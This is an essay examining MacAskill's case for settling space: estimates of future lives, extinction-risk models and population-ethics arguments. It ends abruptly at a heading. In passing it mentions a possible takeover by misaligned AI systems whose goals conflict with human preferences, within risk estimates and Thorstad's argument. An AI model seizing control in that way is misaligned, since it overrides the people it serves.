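# William MacAskill's case for settling space in What We Owe the Future

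## What the book argues and how large a future it expects

*What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a book by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who was then an associate professor at Oxford. It defends longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is a key moral priority of our time. It also presents what MacAskill calls the moral case for space settlement, which means founding a lasting, self-sustaining civilisation beyond Earth and eventually around other stars. Basic Books published it in the United States in August, and Oneworld published it in Britain a month later with the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. MacAskill was already a leading figure in effective altruism, a research field and social movement that looks for the best ways to help others. He had once taken that to mean helping the global poor, and he wanted to write the case for longtermism that would have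 convinced him a decade earlier. Michael Plant (2023) notes in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, an admiring but unpersuaded review, that the book is meant for the general public.

MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. He considers these premises simple and not particularly controversial. He supports the first with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a hiker drops a glass bottle on a trail and a child later cuts herself on the shards. The reason to clear up the glass is the same whether the child would be cut next week or in a century. MacAskill accepts that people may favour their family and fellow citizens, and may feel a debt to contemporaries whose work benefits them. He claims only that future people matter significantly, not that their interests always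 weigh as much as ours.

Plant objects that the conclusion doesn't follow from MacAskill's premises. Philosophers also matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would infer "philosopherism", the view that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The same three claims could be made about almost any group, and MacAskill neither defines "key priority" nor compares the long-term future with a rival such as global poverty.

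This is logically right. If anything separates future people from philosophers, it is how many of them there could be and how much anyone can do for them now. Plant also doubts how much anyone can do. MacAskill's longest historical example is the abolition of slavery, and even if the early abolitionists brought it forward by 300 years, that effect is short compared with a million years. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many future people there could be.

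MacAskill's case for settling space has four steps. First, civilisation could be vastly larger if it spreads to other stars. Second, extra happy lives make the future better. Here he relies on the Total View, which values an outcome by the sum of the wellbeing in it. Third, the future is more likely to be good than bad. Fourth, the people who begin settlement may fix its values for a very long time, so it matters who they are and when they start.

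### How long and how far

The most modest of MacAskill's estimates treats humanity as an ordinary mammal species. Such species last about a million years. At today's population that leaves some 80 trillion people still to come, ten thousand for each person now alive. A much smaller humanity would still dwarf its own past. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, which are fuller online than in print, MacAskill takes a tenth of the present population for the same million years and gets 7.75 × 10¹⁴ years of life. The 3.7 trillion years that people have lived so far come to about 0.5% of that. (The note, number 0.9, has the ratio backwards.)

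Humans have tools and foresight that other mammals lack, so they might last until Earth becomes uninhabitable. The Sun is slowly brightening, and published estimates for the end of complex life or of human habitability range from about 0.8 to 1.3 billion years from now. MacAskill uses a cautious 500 million years because nobody knows which process will make Earth uninhabitable first. One such process could be a fall in carbon dioxide that would kill most trees and many food crops. Estimates of when that would happen range from 100 million to more than 800 million years from now.

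Civilization could last much longer and grow much larger beyond Earth. The Sun will burn for about five billion more years. Stars will keep forming for trillions of years (sources differ on whether it is ten trillion or a hundred trillion), and a few will still shine a million trillion years from now. The Milky Way alone has 100 to 400 billion stars. Toby Ord, a philosopher and colleague of MacAskill's, estimates that the affectable universe, the part that anything leaving Earth today could ever reach or influence, contains about 20 billion galaxies. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg put the number of reachable galaxies at 4.3 billion. MacAskill concedes in the endnotes to What We Owe The Future that Ord's figure may be too high, since it relies on an earlier estimate that later work has questioned.

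A factor of five or ten makes little difference at this scale. Ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years would live a total of 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁸ = 5 × 10¹⁸ years. If ten billion people lived around each of 100 billion stars in a single galaxy for 100 trillion years, the total would be 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁵ years, which is twenty million billion times as many.

MacAskill weighs these possible futures by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 10% chance of lasting 500 million years contributes 50 million years to humanity's life expectancy. A 1% chance of lasting a trillion years contributes ten billion, so the less likely outcome counts for two hundred times as much. MacAskill believes expected value theory is the correct theory of decision, but his one reservation is that a tiny chance of enormous value can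 outweigh any sure good, a problem he sets aside.

### The expected number of lives

In *How many lives does the future hold?*, a background report on the book's website, Toby Newberry (2021) estimates the number of future lives scenario by scenario. For a humanity that never leaves Earth, Newberry begins with natural hazards. Our species has already survived so long that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and Newberry settles on one million. Human-made dangers could shorten this, and the estimates Newberry cites for extinction within a century mostly lie between 1% and 20%. Newberry still keeps one million years as a cautious average, because these dangers can subtract a million years at most, while a humanity that learned to protect itself might add hundreds of millions. If 11 billion people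 live in each century, matching the United Nations' projected population for 2100, a million years would contain at least 100 trillion lives.

Energy limits how many people could live in space. The Sun's output is about two billion times what sustains life on Earth, so Newberry estimates that the Solar System could support 2 × 10¹⁹ people at a time, or roughly 10²⁷ lives over 2.5 billion years. Newberry estimates 10³⁶ lives for the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ for the affectable universe, and far more if many of our successors are digital persons, minds that run on computers and matter morally as people do. The overall expectation is about 10³⁰ lives. What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials*, the web page that introduces the report, describes this figure as more speculative and less robust than the 100 trillion.

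Newberry doesn't give the probabilities behind the 10³⁰ figure but invites readers to enter their own in a linked model. A one-in-a-million chance of filling the Milky Way would be enough to produce it, since 10³⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10³⁰. The entire Earth-bound future, even if it were certain, would add only 10¹⁴, which is too little to affect the total. By the report's own reasoning, the total may even be low. Newberry considers it unduly sceptical to treat intergalactic travel as close to impossible, and anyone who puts the chance of filling the affectable universe above one in 10¹⁵ will get a higher total.

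The arithmetic also contains errors. Multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ people by 100 billion stars gives 2 × 10³⁰ people per century in the galaxy, but Newberry has 10²⁵. For an "extremely conservative reader", who gives settlement of the Solar System one chance in 10,000 and anything further none, Newberry's report shows 10²⁸ expected lives, but the inputs multiply to about 10²³. That is still a billion times the Earth-bound figure, so the conclusion that space dominates the sum survives. But nobody should quote 10³⁰ as a measurement, and how comfortable a reader is with it depends on the odds they give of reaching the stars. MacAskill's reservation about tiny probabilities hardly applies if they put those odds at one in ten, though it clearly might at one in a billion.

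Newberry also considers Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument, which would undercut every large estimate. If the future is enormous, we are among the earliest of all the people who will ever live. Only a tiny share of people can be that early, so it would be surprising if we were. Newberry answers that this reasoning remains highly contentious. If one also assumes that a person is more likely to exist in a world with more people, the two effects cancel exactly. At most, the argument provides a starting probability, which evidence about stars and extinction rates can then change.

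### If the risk of extinction stays high

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, questions how long these estimates assume humanity will last. In *High risk, low reward* he supposes that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of further centuries, (1 − *r*)/*r*. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at one in six. If that were a constant risk of extinction, humanity could expect five more centuries. Newberry's estimate assumes a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which requires an *r* of about 0.01%. Ord's figure for natural hazards alone is also 0.01%, so on a constant-risk model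 the 100 trillion estimate requires human-made risk to be about zero.

MacAskill is less pessimistic than Ord. He puts the chance that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%, plus about 3% for a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human preferences. If we exclude the takeover risk and assume the remaining risk stays constant each century, civilisation's expected future is between 99 and 999 centuries, which is long by the standards of recorded history but far short of a million years.

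Small risks mount up over such spans. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separates the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over *N* periods, which is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. MacAskill's 10% chance of lasting 500 million years sounds modest. Over five million centuries it requires a risk below one in two million per century. Thorstad recalculated the estimates of future lives with a constant risk built in:

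| Scenario | No allowance for extinction risk | 0.1% per century | 1% per century | 20% per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, a million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹³ | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10²² | 10²¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10²⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The values in the bottom row are large even at a 20% risk per century, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the first century. Light takes a thousand centuries to cross the Milky Way, and at that level of risk the chance of surviving that long is about 10⁻⁹⁷.

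He also objects that these estimates count how many people there is room for and ignore how many children people choose to have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most developed countries. If the world converges on 1.66 births per woman and stays there, demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion people are still to be born. Thorstad is right that an estimate of capacity is not a forecast. But the projection holds one fertility rate fixed for many centuries, and even a small chance of a different outcome can greatly change the expected number of future lives. A 1% chance of a steady population of ten billion for a million years adds a trillion expected lives, over thirty times the projected total.

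The standard reply to the argument from constant risk is that risk may fall permanently. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils, in which humanity has gained dangerous technology before learning to manage it. Suppose the risk is one in six per century during this period and 0.01% per century afterward. If the period lasts two centuries, Thorstad's formula gives an expected future of about 6,900 centuries. The expected future falls to about 1,600 centuries if the period lasts ten centuries, and to about six if it lasts fifty.

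Thorstad doubts that the drop in risk will come soon enough or be large enough. He says that appeals to growing wisdom lack detail. He also objects that Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from new technology. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage every such risk. That could also bring the value lock-in MacAskill fears, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time.

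MacAskill doesn't need to show that risk will fall, though, to expect a large future. Nobody knows *r*, so the expected duration is an average over its possible values, and the low values contribute most of it. If someone assigns a 99% probability to a constant risk of one in six per century and 1% to a constant risk of one in a million, the expected duration is about 10,000 centuries, nearly all of it from the 1% case. Thorstad's formula implies a short expected future only for someone almost certain that risk will stay high. The formula is a stronger objection to Thorstad's main target, the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, because with constant risk, removing all of this century's danger gains only one century's worth of value.

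Settling space might itself reduce the risk. Brad Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, an essay against the moral case for expansion into space, quotes Ord's version of the idea, that humanity could survive indefinitely if the number of settlements keeps growing and catastrophe strikes each one independently. If each of five settlements had an independent one-in-six chance of perishing in a given century, the chance of all five perishing in that century would be 1 in 7,776. The argument depends on the risks being independent, and Thorstad notes that Ord himself is not convinced that settlement would end the danger.

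Thorstad grants that settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. But those make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. Engineered pathogens and misaligned AI make up much of the rest, and people who can travel between planets can carry a pathogen with them. Thorstad also does not expect a few colonists on Mars to stop an AI that had taken control of all life on Earth. Settling other star systems would offer better protection, because a catastrophe cannot travel faster than light and other systems would have years of warning. Thorstad replies that settlement on that scale is many millennia away. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity has about one chance in 9,000 of surviving the first five thousand years of that wait. At 1% per century, the upper end of MacAskill's range, the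 chance is about 60%.

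## Why more happy lives would be better, and the case for settling space

A future with room for 10³⁵ years of life is only worth working for if filling it would make the world better. Suppose a disaster killed 99% of the eight billion people now alive. MacAskill thinks it would be far worse if the other 80 million died too, because then nobody would ever live again. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of the book for the *Boston Review*, Kieran Setiya finds it natural to think that losing everyone would be only slightly worse. This disagreement is about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well they should live. Setiya thinks the claims MacAskill makes about it in chapter 8 are contentious and counterintuitive.

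### The intuition of neutrality

MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973 by saying that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Few people are neutral about creating miserable lives, though, and many who share Narveson's intuition also accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy life is not good in itself.

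MacAskill thinks any argument that creating a miserable life is bad would also be a good argument that creating a happy one is good. This claim is too strong, because someone might hold that suffering is a problem for whoever suffers, while absent happiness is no problem when nobody exists to miss it. Someone else might think happiness is just freedom from pain and craving, so that even a perfectly contented life is no better than no life.

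MacAskill also pictures his young nieces and nephews growing up to live rewarding lives, and finds it intuitive that the world is a little better for their existence. Hyde's hostile essay *The Problem with Longtermism* (2023) dismisses this as an anecdote. A bigger weakness is that these children already exist. Most defenders of neutrality agree that it is good for an existing child's life to go well, and deny only that the prospect of a good life was a reason to create the child.

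His next argument starts from biology. A child's identity depends on which of about 200 million sperm reaches the egg, so a slight delay produces a different child. In the endnotes, MacAskill estimates that there is one conception for every 29,000 days of human life. A policy that alters the schedules of a million people for a single day affects about 34 conceptions, and those children go on to affect others. Eventually almost everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Most of us still think a wise policy can improve the distant future. Since it can't do so by helping people who would have lived anyway, MacAskill concludes that bringing happier people into existence must be an improvement.

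Plant draws a different lesson from the same biology. Suppose a policy means that Bob exists and Angela doesn't. The policy hasn't made things better for Angela, and on Plant's view it hasn't benefited Bob either, because existence is never better for a person than non-existence. If so, MacAskill's premise that we can make future people's lives go better looks false. Plant also thinks "future people count" hides a premise that is harder to accept, that hypothetical people count. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, but almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because their existence depends on our choices. He asks whether we can harm James Bond, though he admits that Bond is fictional rather than hypothetical.

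MacAskill can answer that the outcome with Bob is better for the world even if it isn't better for Bob. This answer works when one person replaces another. But settling space would add people, and Hyde is right that improving the future is not the same as adding happy people to it. Someone can prefer a happier next generation to a less happy one of the same size without caring whether the next generation is larger.

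### Broome's argument and how to resist it

A better argument comes from John Broome, one of MacAskill's doctoral supervisors. It starts with a couple choosing between having no child, having a child who is often in pain but has a good life overall, and having a healthy child with a better life.

1. By neutrality, having the child in pain is neither better nor worse than having no child, so the two are equally good.
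2. By the same reasoning, having the healthy child and having no child are equally good.
3. Having the child in pain and having the healthy child are therefore equally good.
4. But having the healthy child is better, so neutrality is false.

Hyde calls this circular because it relies on a value judgement about people who don't yet exist. But step 4 only compares two lives that the couple might create, so a person can accept it without thinking that having either child is better than having none.

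The weak point is in steps 1 and 2, which move from "neither better nor worse" to "equally good". That follows only if the ranking of outcomes is complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Setiya denies this. He thinks that staying childless and having a child whose life is good enough are "on a par", as the careers of philosopher and poet may be. A pay rise would improve the philosopher's career without making it better than the poet's.

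MacAskill acknowledges this option in endnote 8.30 of What We Owe the Future, where he describes a view on which some added lives make two populations incomparable. To keep the discussion manageable, he then assumes completeness, meaning that any two populations can be compared. His argument therefore defeats only one version of neutrality.

The other version has the awkward consequence that adding a supposedly neutral life can cancel a harm to someone else. Take a family with one daughter, whose wellbeing is 50, and suppose that adding a son at 40 is on a par with not having him. Now suppose instead that the son is at 60 and the daughter at 45. Most people would call this better than 50 for her and 40 for him, since the better-off child has 60 rather than 50 and the worse-off child has 45 rather than 40. If it were nonetheless worse than having no son, then having no son would also be better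 than having him at 40, which contradicts the assumption that those two are on a par. So having the son at 60 is not worse than having no son, even though the daughter's wellbeing drops from 50 to 45.

The philosopher Richard Chappell raises further objections to Setiya in *Puzzles for Everyone*. Neutrality implies that a future utopia is no better in prospect than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for people alive today could make up for humanity dying out after them. Chappell adds that nobody is neutral about extra good years in their own life. A defender of neutrality can reply that someone who dies early loses those years, whereas someone who is never created loses nothing. Living people may also care far more about humanity's survival than about any party. The comparison between utopia and a barren rock is harder to answer, because it concerns a time when nobody now alive will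 be left to care.

Setiya says we should welcome a person's existence once they are born, but that we need not have thought beforehand that it would improve the world. A reviewer in City Journal asks how adding something good and nothing bad could fail to be an improvement. The reviewer assumes that creating a life is good if the life is good for the person living it, which Setiya denies.

The Asymmetry can also imply that an empty future would be better than a populated one. Any large population will probably include some miserable people, and on this view their lives count against the future while happy lives add nothing. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, argues that it is hard to interpret the intuition in a way that avoids reasons to prefer an empty future. Those reasons would also count against settling space.

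### The Total View and the Repugnant Conclusion

If adding happy people is good, a theory must explain how to weigh the number of people against their quality of life. One candidate theory, which economists often assume without saying so, judges populations by their average wellbeing. What We Owe the Future's endnotes give a counterexample to one version of this theory. In it, ten million people have a wellbeing of −100, far below the point where life is worth living. Adding ten billion people at −99.9 raises the average, so it counts as an improvement under this theory.

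MacAskill favours the Total View, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. It implies that for any population of very happy people, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total of one trillion, but two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have twice that.

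Rejecting the Total View is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose there are ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 100. The first change raises them all to 101 and adds a trillion people at 1. Everyone who already existed is better off, and the new people have lives worth living, so this looks like an improvement. The second change gives all 1.01 trillion people a wellbeing of 2. Total wellbeing rises from 2.01 to 2.02 trillion, the average rises too, and inequality disappears. If each change is an improvement, the vast population at 2 is better than the original ten billion at 100.

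MacAskill calls the premises of such arguments close to indisputable. Hyde replies that this makes the conclusion a paradox but gives us no reason to accept it. In 2021 MacAskill and 28 others signed a statement saying that a theory need not be rejected just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Plant worries that readers will think philosophers have grudgingly agreed on the Total View, which many still regard as untenable. The statement removes one objection to the Total View, but people can sign it without believing that view.

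### Moral uncertainty and the critical level

MacAskill considers other moral theories besides the Total View. He weights each theory's recommendations by the probability that the theory is correct, as a careful person would when uncertain about facts. On one rival theory, adding a life makes the world better only if that life's wellbeing exceeds a critical level. If the critical level is *c*, adding *n* lives at wellbeing *w* changes the value of the world by *n*(*w* − *c*). The Total View is the case where *c* is zero.

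Suppose someone is 80% confident in the Total View and 20% confident in a critical level of 10. If both theories measure value in the same units, the expected value of adding *n* lives at wellbeing *w* is 0.8*nw* + 0.2*n*(*w* − 10) = *n*(*w* − 2), so the person should act as if the critical level were 2. Adding ten billion lives at wellbeing 5 then has an expected value of 10 billion × (5 − 2) = 30 billion. If the two probabilities are reversed, the effective critical level is 8 and adding the same lives has an expected value of −30 billion.

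MacAskill arrives at a "low but positive" critical level. As Plant notes, a low level gives nearly the same results as the Total View, while higher ones weaken the case for longtermism. Any positive level blocks the first step of the argument above if the added lives fall far enough below it, but it also leads to what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. With *c* at 2, adding a billion people at wellbeing 1 subtracts one billion from the total, while adding ten million people at −50 subtracts only 520 million. The theory therefore ranks creating ten million wretched people above creating a billion whose lives are worth living.

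MacAskill cites work by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord for the claim that this method still yields a low critical level when someone also takes neutrality seriously. Their analysis appears to leave out the Asymmetry. Someone split evenly between the Total View and the Asymmetry would count a new life at 5 as worth 2.5 and a new life at −5 as the full −5. The critical level stays at zero, but offsetting one life at −5 now takes two lives at 5. At 90% confidence in the Asymmetry, it takes ten. Some theories go further and deny that happiness has any value beyond the relief of suffering. Giving them weight would also raise the critical level.

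### What people say when asked

MacAskill also appeals to psychology. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants thought that creating a single happy person was good and creating a single unhappy person was bad, to about the same degree. MacAskill cites this result as evidence against neutrality.

Other results from the same research support his case less well. Participants thought a population needed at least three happy people for every unhappy one before its existence was better than its non-existence. Their preference for a larger happy population weakened as populations grew, while their preference for a smaller unhappy one strengthened. They also cared about average happiness, and on average favoured 4,000 people at +60 over 6,000 at +40, although the totals are the same. Caviola and colleagues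 even found them willing to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, though prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for the higher total.

The wording made a large difference. In a pilot with 172 participants, the researchers described a new world in which ten people generally suffer, and asked how many happy people it would also need before the participant would push a button to create it. The median ratio was 100 happy people to 1 suffering person. Another pilot, with 101 participants, described a magical machine that creates one person. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), participants rated creating a happy person 4.4, barely above neutral, and creating an unhappy one 1.4. Althaus attributes this apparently strong support for the Asymmetry to the machine or the button, and warns against drawing strong inferences from one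 such study.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, says some of the results seem contradictory. He is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the Asymmetry, since their answers may depend on which populations they are choosing between (*Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical intuitions*). In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that the 100-to-1 answer might carry over to colonising space, which also means populating new worlds, but concedes that nobody has tested this directly. If it did carry over, a settlement would need to keep miserable lives below about 1% of its population. Neither side can rely much on these answers, because a button can change them so much.

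### From more people to other stars

If *w* − *c* is positive and stays constant, doubling *n* doubles the value, so MacAskill can say that a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good. Earth limits both how long a civilisation can last and how large it can grow, and the moral case for settling other star systems is that doing so would relax both limits. Settlement would be enormously important if the resulting society flourished, but if *w* fell below *c*, doubling the civilisation's size would make it twice as bad.

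The chapter doesn't show that people living beyond Earth would have lives above the critical level, or how strong a reason anyone has to bring about a better outcome when doing so makes people alive now worse off. Setiya calculates that if eight trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save eight million lives in expectation, so a strict utilitarian should do that rather than save a million people today. Setiya accepts that effective altruists can respect rights and need not be utilitarians, and Chappell points out that MacAskill's longtermism is much weaker than total utilitarianism. But a weaker principle doesn't determine how strong the reason to settle space is. Gottlieb, in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, treats the value of a vast future and the perils of space colonies separately, and a full case would have to weigh one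 against the other.

In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Rupert Read and Émile Torres object to the pursuit of ever greater numbers. They imagine 10⁴⁵ digital people living happily in computer simulations across the Milky Way. They argue that anyone who finds this attractive and feasible will care much less about how our actions affect people alive today. MacAskill's formula does lack a stopping point, since *n*(*w* − *c*) keeps growing with *n*.

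In an endnote to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill cites Teruji Thomas and Christian Tarsney for the claim that other theories of population ethics converge on the critical level view in practice. The average view shows how this can happen. If *N* people have average wellbeing *a*, adding *n* people at *w* changes the average by *n*(*w* − *a*)/(*N* + *n*), which is positive exactly when *w* exceeds *a*, so the existing average acts as a critical level. But the gain grows in proportion to *n* only while *n* is small compared with *N*. Settling a galaxy would make *n* large compared with *N*, unless the universe already holds enormous populations. The gain would then level off near *w* − *a*, and filling a second galaxy would add almost nothing. Someone who holds the average view could therefore welcome a flourishing civilisation but see little reason to keep expanding it.

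Schliesser (2023), in *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, worries about who would produce all these people. MacAskill says that children grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and develop new ideas, and that a sufficiently good life is also good for the child. He opposes governments that restrict contraception or abortion. Schliesser replies that this position still allows policies favouring the children, or the parents, whom a government considers most useful, and he notes that population ethics has repeatedly been entangled with eugenics. MacAskill's argument doesn't require such policies. Schliesser also observes that someone can want civilisation to continue for the sake of peace, leisure or the arts and sciences, without adding up wellbeing.

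*The Colonialism of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds an unexamined thread of colonialism in the book. The essay accepts responsible colonisation, if such a thing is possible, but suggests that chapter 8 is really about whether more mildly happy people are worth a mass extinction. The comparison with historical colonisation is weak in one respect, because colonisers took land from the people living on it and nobody has found inhabitants around other stars. The worry about other species is stronger. MacAskill writes in an endnote that if something close to a critical level view is right, we should regard the existence of most wild animals as a bad thing, since even those with positive wellbeing probably fall below the level. On that measure, replacing wild animals with moderately happy people could count as two gains, one from removing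 the animals and one from adding the people.

In the anthropology journal *Terrain*, Tabas accuses MacAskill of embracing the Repugnant Conclusion on a cosmic scale. He claims the number of people in space would justify expansion even if they all lived the worst lives imaginable. This is wrong because lives with negative wellbeing reduce the total, and a positive critical level also excludes lives barely worth living. Tabas's better objection is that advocates of settlement count future lives without asking what those lives would be like. NASA compared the astronaut Scott Kelly, who had spent a year in orbit, with his twin on Earth. Christopher Mason, one of the scientists who studied Kelly, concluded that even surviving a trip to Mars would require engineering protections into astronauts' bodies. Tabas thinks a legitimate case for leaving Earth must show how good life could be for a finite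 number of vulnerable, mortal people.

He also suspects that a civilisation, like a person, can live well only if it expects to end. He compares pursuing endless lives to accumulating money, which Aristotle said has no natural limit. If Tabas is right, a civilisation could be complete, and doubling its size wouldn't make it twice as good. But this is no objection to settling space as such, because the stars will burn out too, and a civilisation spread among them could still expect to end.

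## Whether the future will be good or bad

Settling other stars would multiply whatever kind of life civilisation has, so MacAskill also needs to show that this life would probably be good. Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that "might" falls far short of "will". Others are confident that the future will not be good. David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or conscious life of any kind. MacAskill takes up the question in chapter 9, beginning with people alive today.

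### People alive today

Much of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. But the ladder doesn't mark the point below which a life is worse than no life. MacAskill found only two small studies that tried to locate it. People in Ghana and Kenya put it at 0.6, and a British study put it between 1 and 2.

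About 5% of the world's people place themselves at 0 or 1, and another 5% at 2. On the British figure, roughly one person in twenty has a life below neutral, or one in ten if people at 2 count. On the African figure, only people at 0 have lives below neutral. In an endnote to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill warns against firm conclusions, because the British study had just 70 participants and some misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that no step on the ladder is below neutral, while a significant minority implied that a life at 0 is infinitely bad, so an average of the answers means little. People also compare themselves with those around them, so a 5 in a poor village and a 5 in London may describe very different lives.

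Ed Diener and colleagues asked about feelings instead, and found that 74% of respondents had felt more positive than negative feelings the day before, while 18% had felt more negative than positive. MacAskill distrusts this result because of how they calculated it. They averaged the answers to two positive questions (whether people smiled or laughed, and whether they felt much enjoyment) and subtracted the average of four negative ones (worry, sadness, depression and anger). Someone who answers yes only to laughing and to depression scores 1/2 − 1/4, and is therefore counted as having felt more positive than negative feelings.

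Matt Killingsworth and colleagues tried a third approach in 2020. They asked people during the day whether they would rather skip what they were doing. In a smaller study, people looked back over their day and chose what they would have skipped. People might choose to skip even an enjoyable experience out of impatience, such as a pleasant drive to a theme park. MacAskill replies that people skipped about as much time when looking back, when they had nothing to be impatient for, and that happier people skipped less. His reply is fair, but the share of time skipped doesn't capture intensity, because an hour of agony and an hour of boredom both count as one hour.

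MacAskill also commissioned a survey from Lucius Caviola and others in 2021. The same caution about wording applies to its results as to Caviola's work on population ethics.

The ladder studies suggest that most people have lives above zero. That isn't quite enough for MacAskill, whose critical level is also above zero. For the future, it matters more whether growing wealth makes people happier. Richard Easterlin has long argued that it doesn't in the long run, while Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that people in richer countries are more satisfied. Yet rural, semi-nomadic Himba herders scored higher on life satisfaction than a matched British sample.

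### Animals

An assessment of the world today also has to include animals. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900 and now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. In 2019, federally inspected plants in the United States scalded 440,000 chickens alive. The economist Bailey Norwood thinks most chickens raised for meat have lives worth living, but MacAskill calls him a rare exception, and Norwood's co-author disagrees with him.

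MacAskill compares species by weighting animals by how many neurons they have. A chicken has roughly one four-hundredth as many as a human, so 20 billion chickens would count for as much as 50 million people. The supplementary page for What We Owe the Future supports this approach by observing that many people would feel worse about harming an elephant than a tadpole. But neuron counts may be a better guide to intelligence than to the capacity to suffer. MacAskill also has to leave out invertebrates, because if they were included, we would focus entirely on nematodes, which are tiny roundworms, if we went by simple neuron counts.

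In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) takes a darker view of farming. He and Moorhouse think the suffering it causes may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Wild animals are harder to judge. Various studies have found more of the stress hormone cortisol in wild animals than in domesticated ones, which some people take as evidence that captivity can be better than life in the wild.

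None of this shows what life around other stars would be like, because settlers could leave farms and wild animals behind or take both with them.

### Eutopia and anti-eutopia

MacAskill begins by arguing that people often pursue things because they are good, for themselves or for others, but rarely because they are bad. Someone who has a painful operation wants the cure, and the pain is a side effect. As people gain wealth and technology, they should get more of what they want. He then compares eutopia, the best possible future, with anti-eutopia, the worst. It is easy to see why a civilisation would devote its resources to flourishing, but much harder to see why one would devote them to misery. One possible reason is that malevolent people might gain power, a danger MacAskill discusses by drawing on an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann.

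However, the worst future may be more bad than the best is good. One possible explanation is that natural selection made the worst pains stronger than the greatest pleasures, because an injury can instantly end an animal's chances of having more offspring, while a single mating adds only a few. Designed minds wouldn't have to share this imbalance. Very good experiences may also be better than most people realise. MacAskill quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote that for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy "one could give up ten years of life". In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubted that he would have made the trade.

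Suppose eutopia has value *B* and probability *p*, and anti-eutopia has value −*W* and probability *q*. Counting only these two futures, the expected value is *pB* − *qW*, which is positive only if *p*/*q* is greater than *W*/*B*. If anti-eutopia is 100 times as bad as eutopia is good, eutopia must be more than 100 times as likely for the expected value to be positive. With *B* = 1 and *W* = 100, a 10% chance of eutopia and a 0.05% chance of anti-eutopia give an expected value of 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. If the chance of anti-eutopia is instead 0.2%, the expected value is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

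MacAskill judges that eutopia is so much more likely than anti-eutopia that this outweighs anti-eutopia being more bad than eutopia is good. But nobody has measured how much more likely the one is or how much worse the other is, and we can hardly tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance by reflecting on human motives.

The two extremes also leave out almost all possible futures. MacAskill introduces them only to "make some progress" on a hard question. They account for about 10% of the probability in the favourable example above. If the futures in the other 90% are on average 6% as bad as eutopia is good, the total becomes negative.

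People run factory farms to produce cheap meat, and the chickens' suffering is a by-product. Settlers might likewise spread wild animals that suffer to new planets, or create digital workers without caring how they feel. The argument from motives explains why people rarely aim at great harm, but they could still cause it while pursuing other goals.

One reply is that a side effect lasts only while people find it too expensive to remove. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse from Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill now works, suggests that a minority who care about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them better, if better treatment is cheap. Yet factory farming grew as the world became richer. The essay also points out that chickens can't organise or strike, and that people could design digital minds that never complain. MacAskill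 has a good reason to think eutopia is more likely than anti-eutopia, but that alone doesn't make the future positive in expectation.

### Whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

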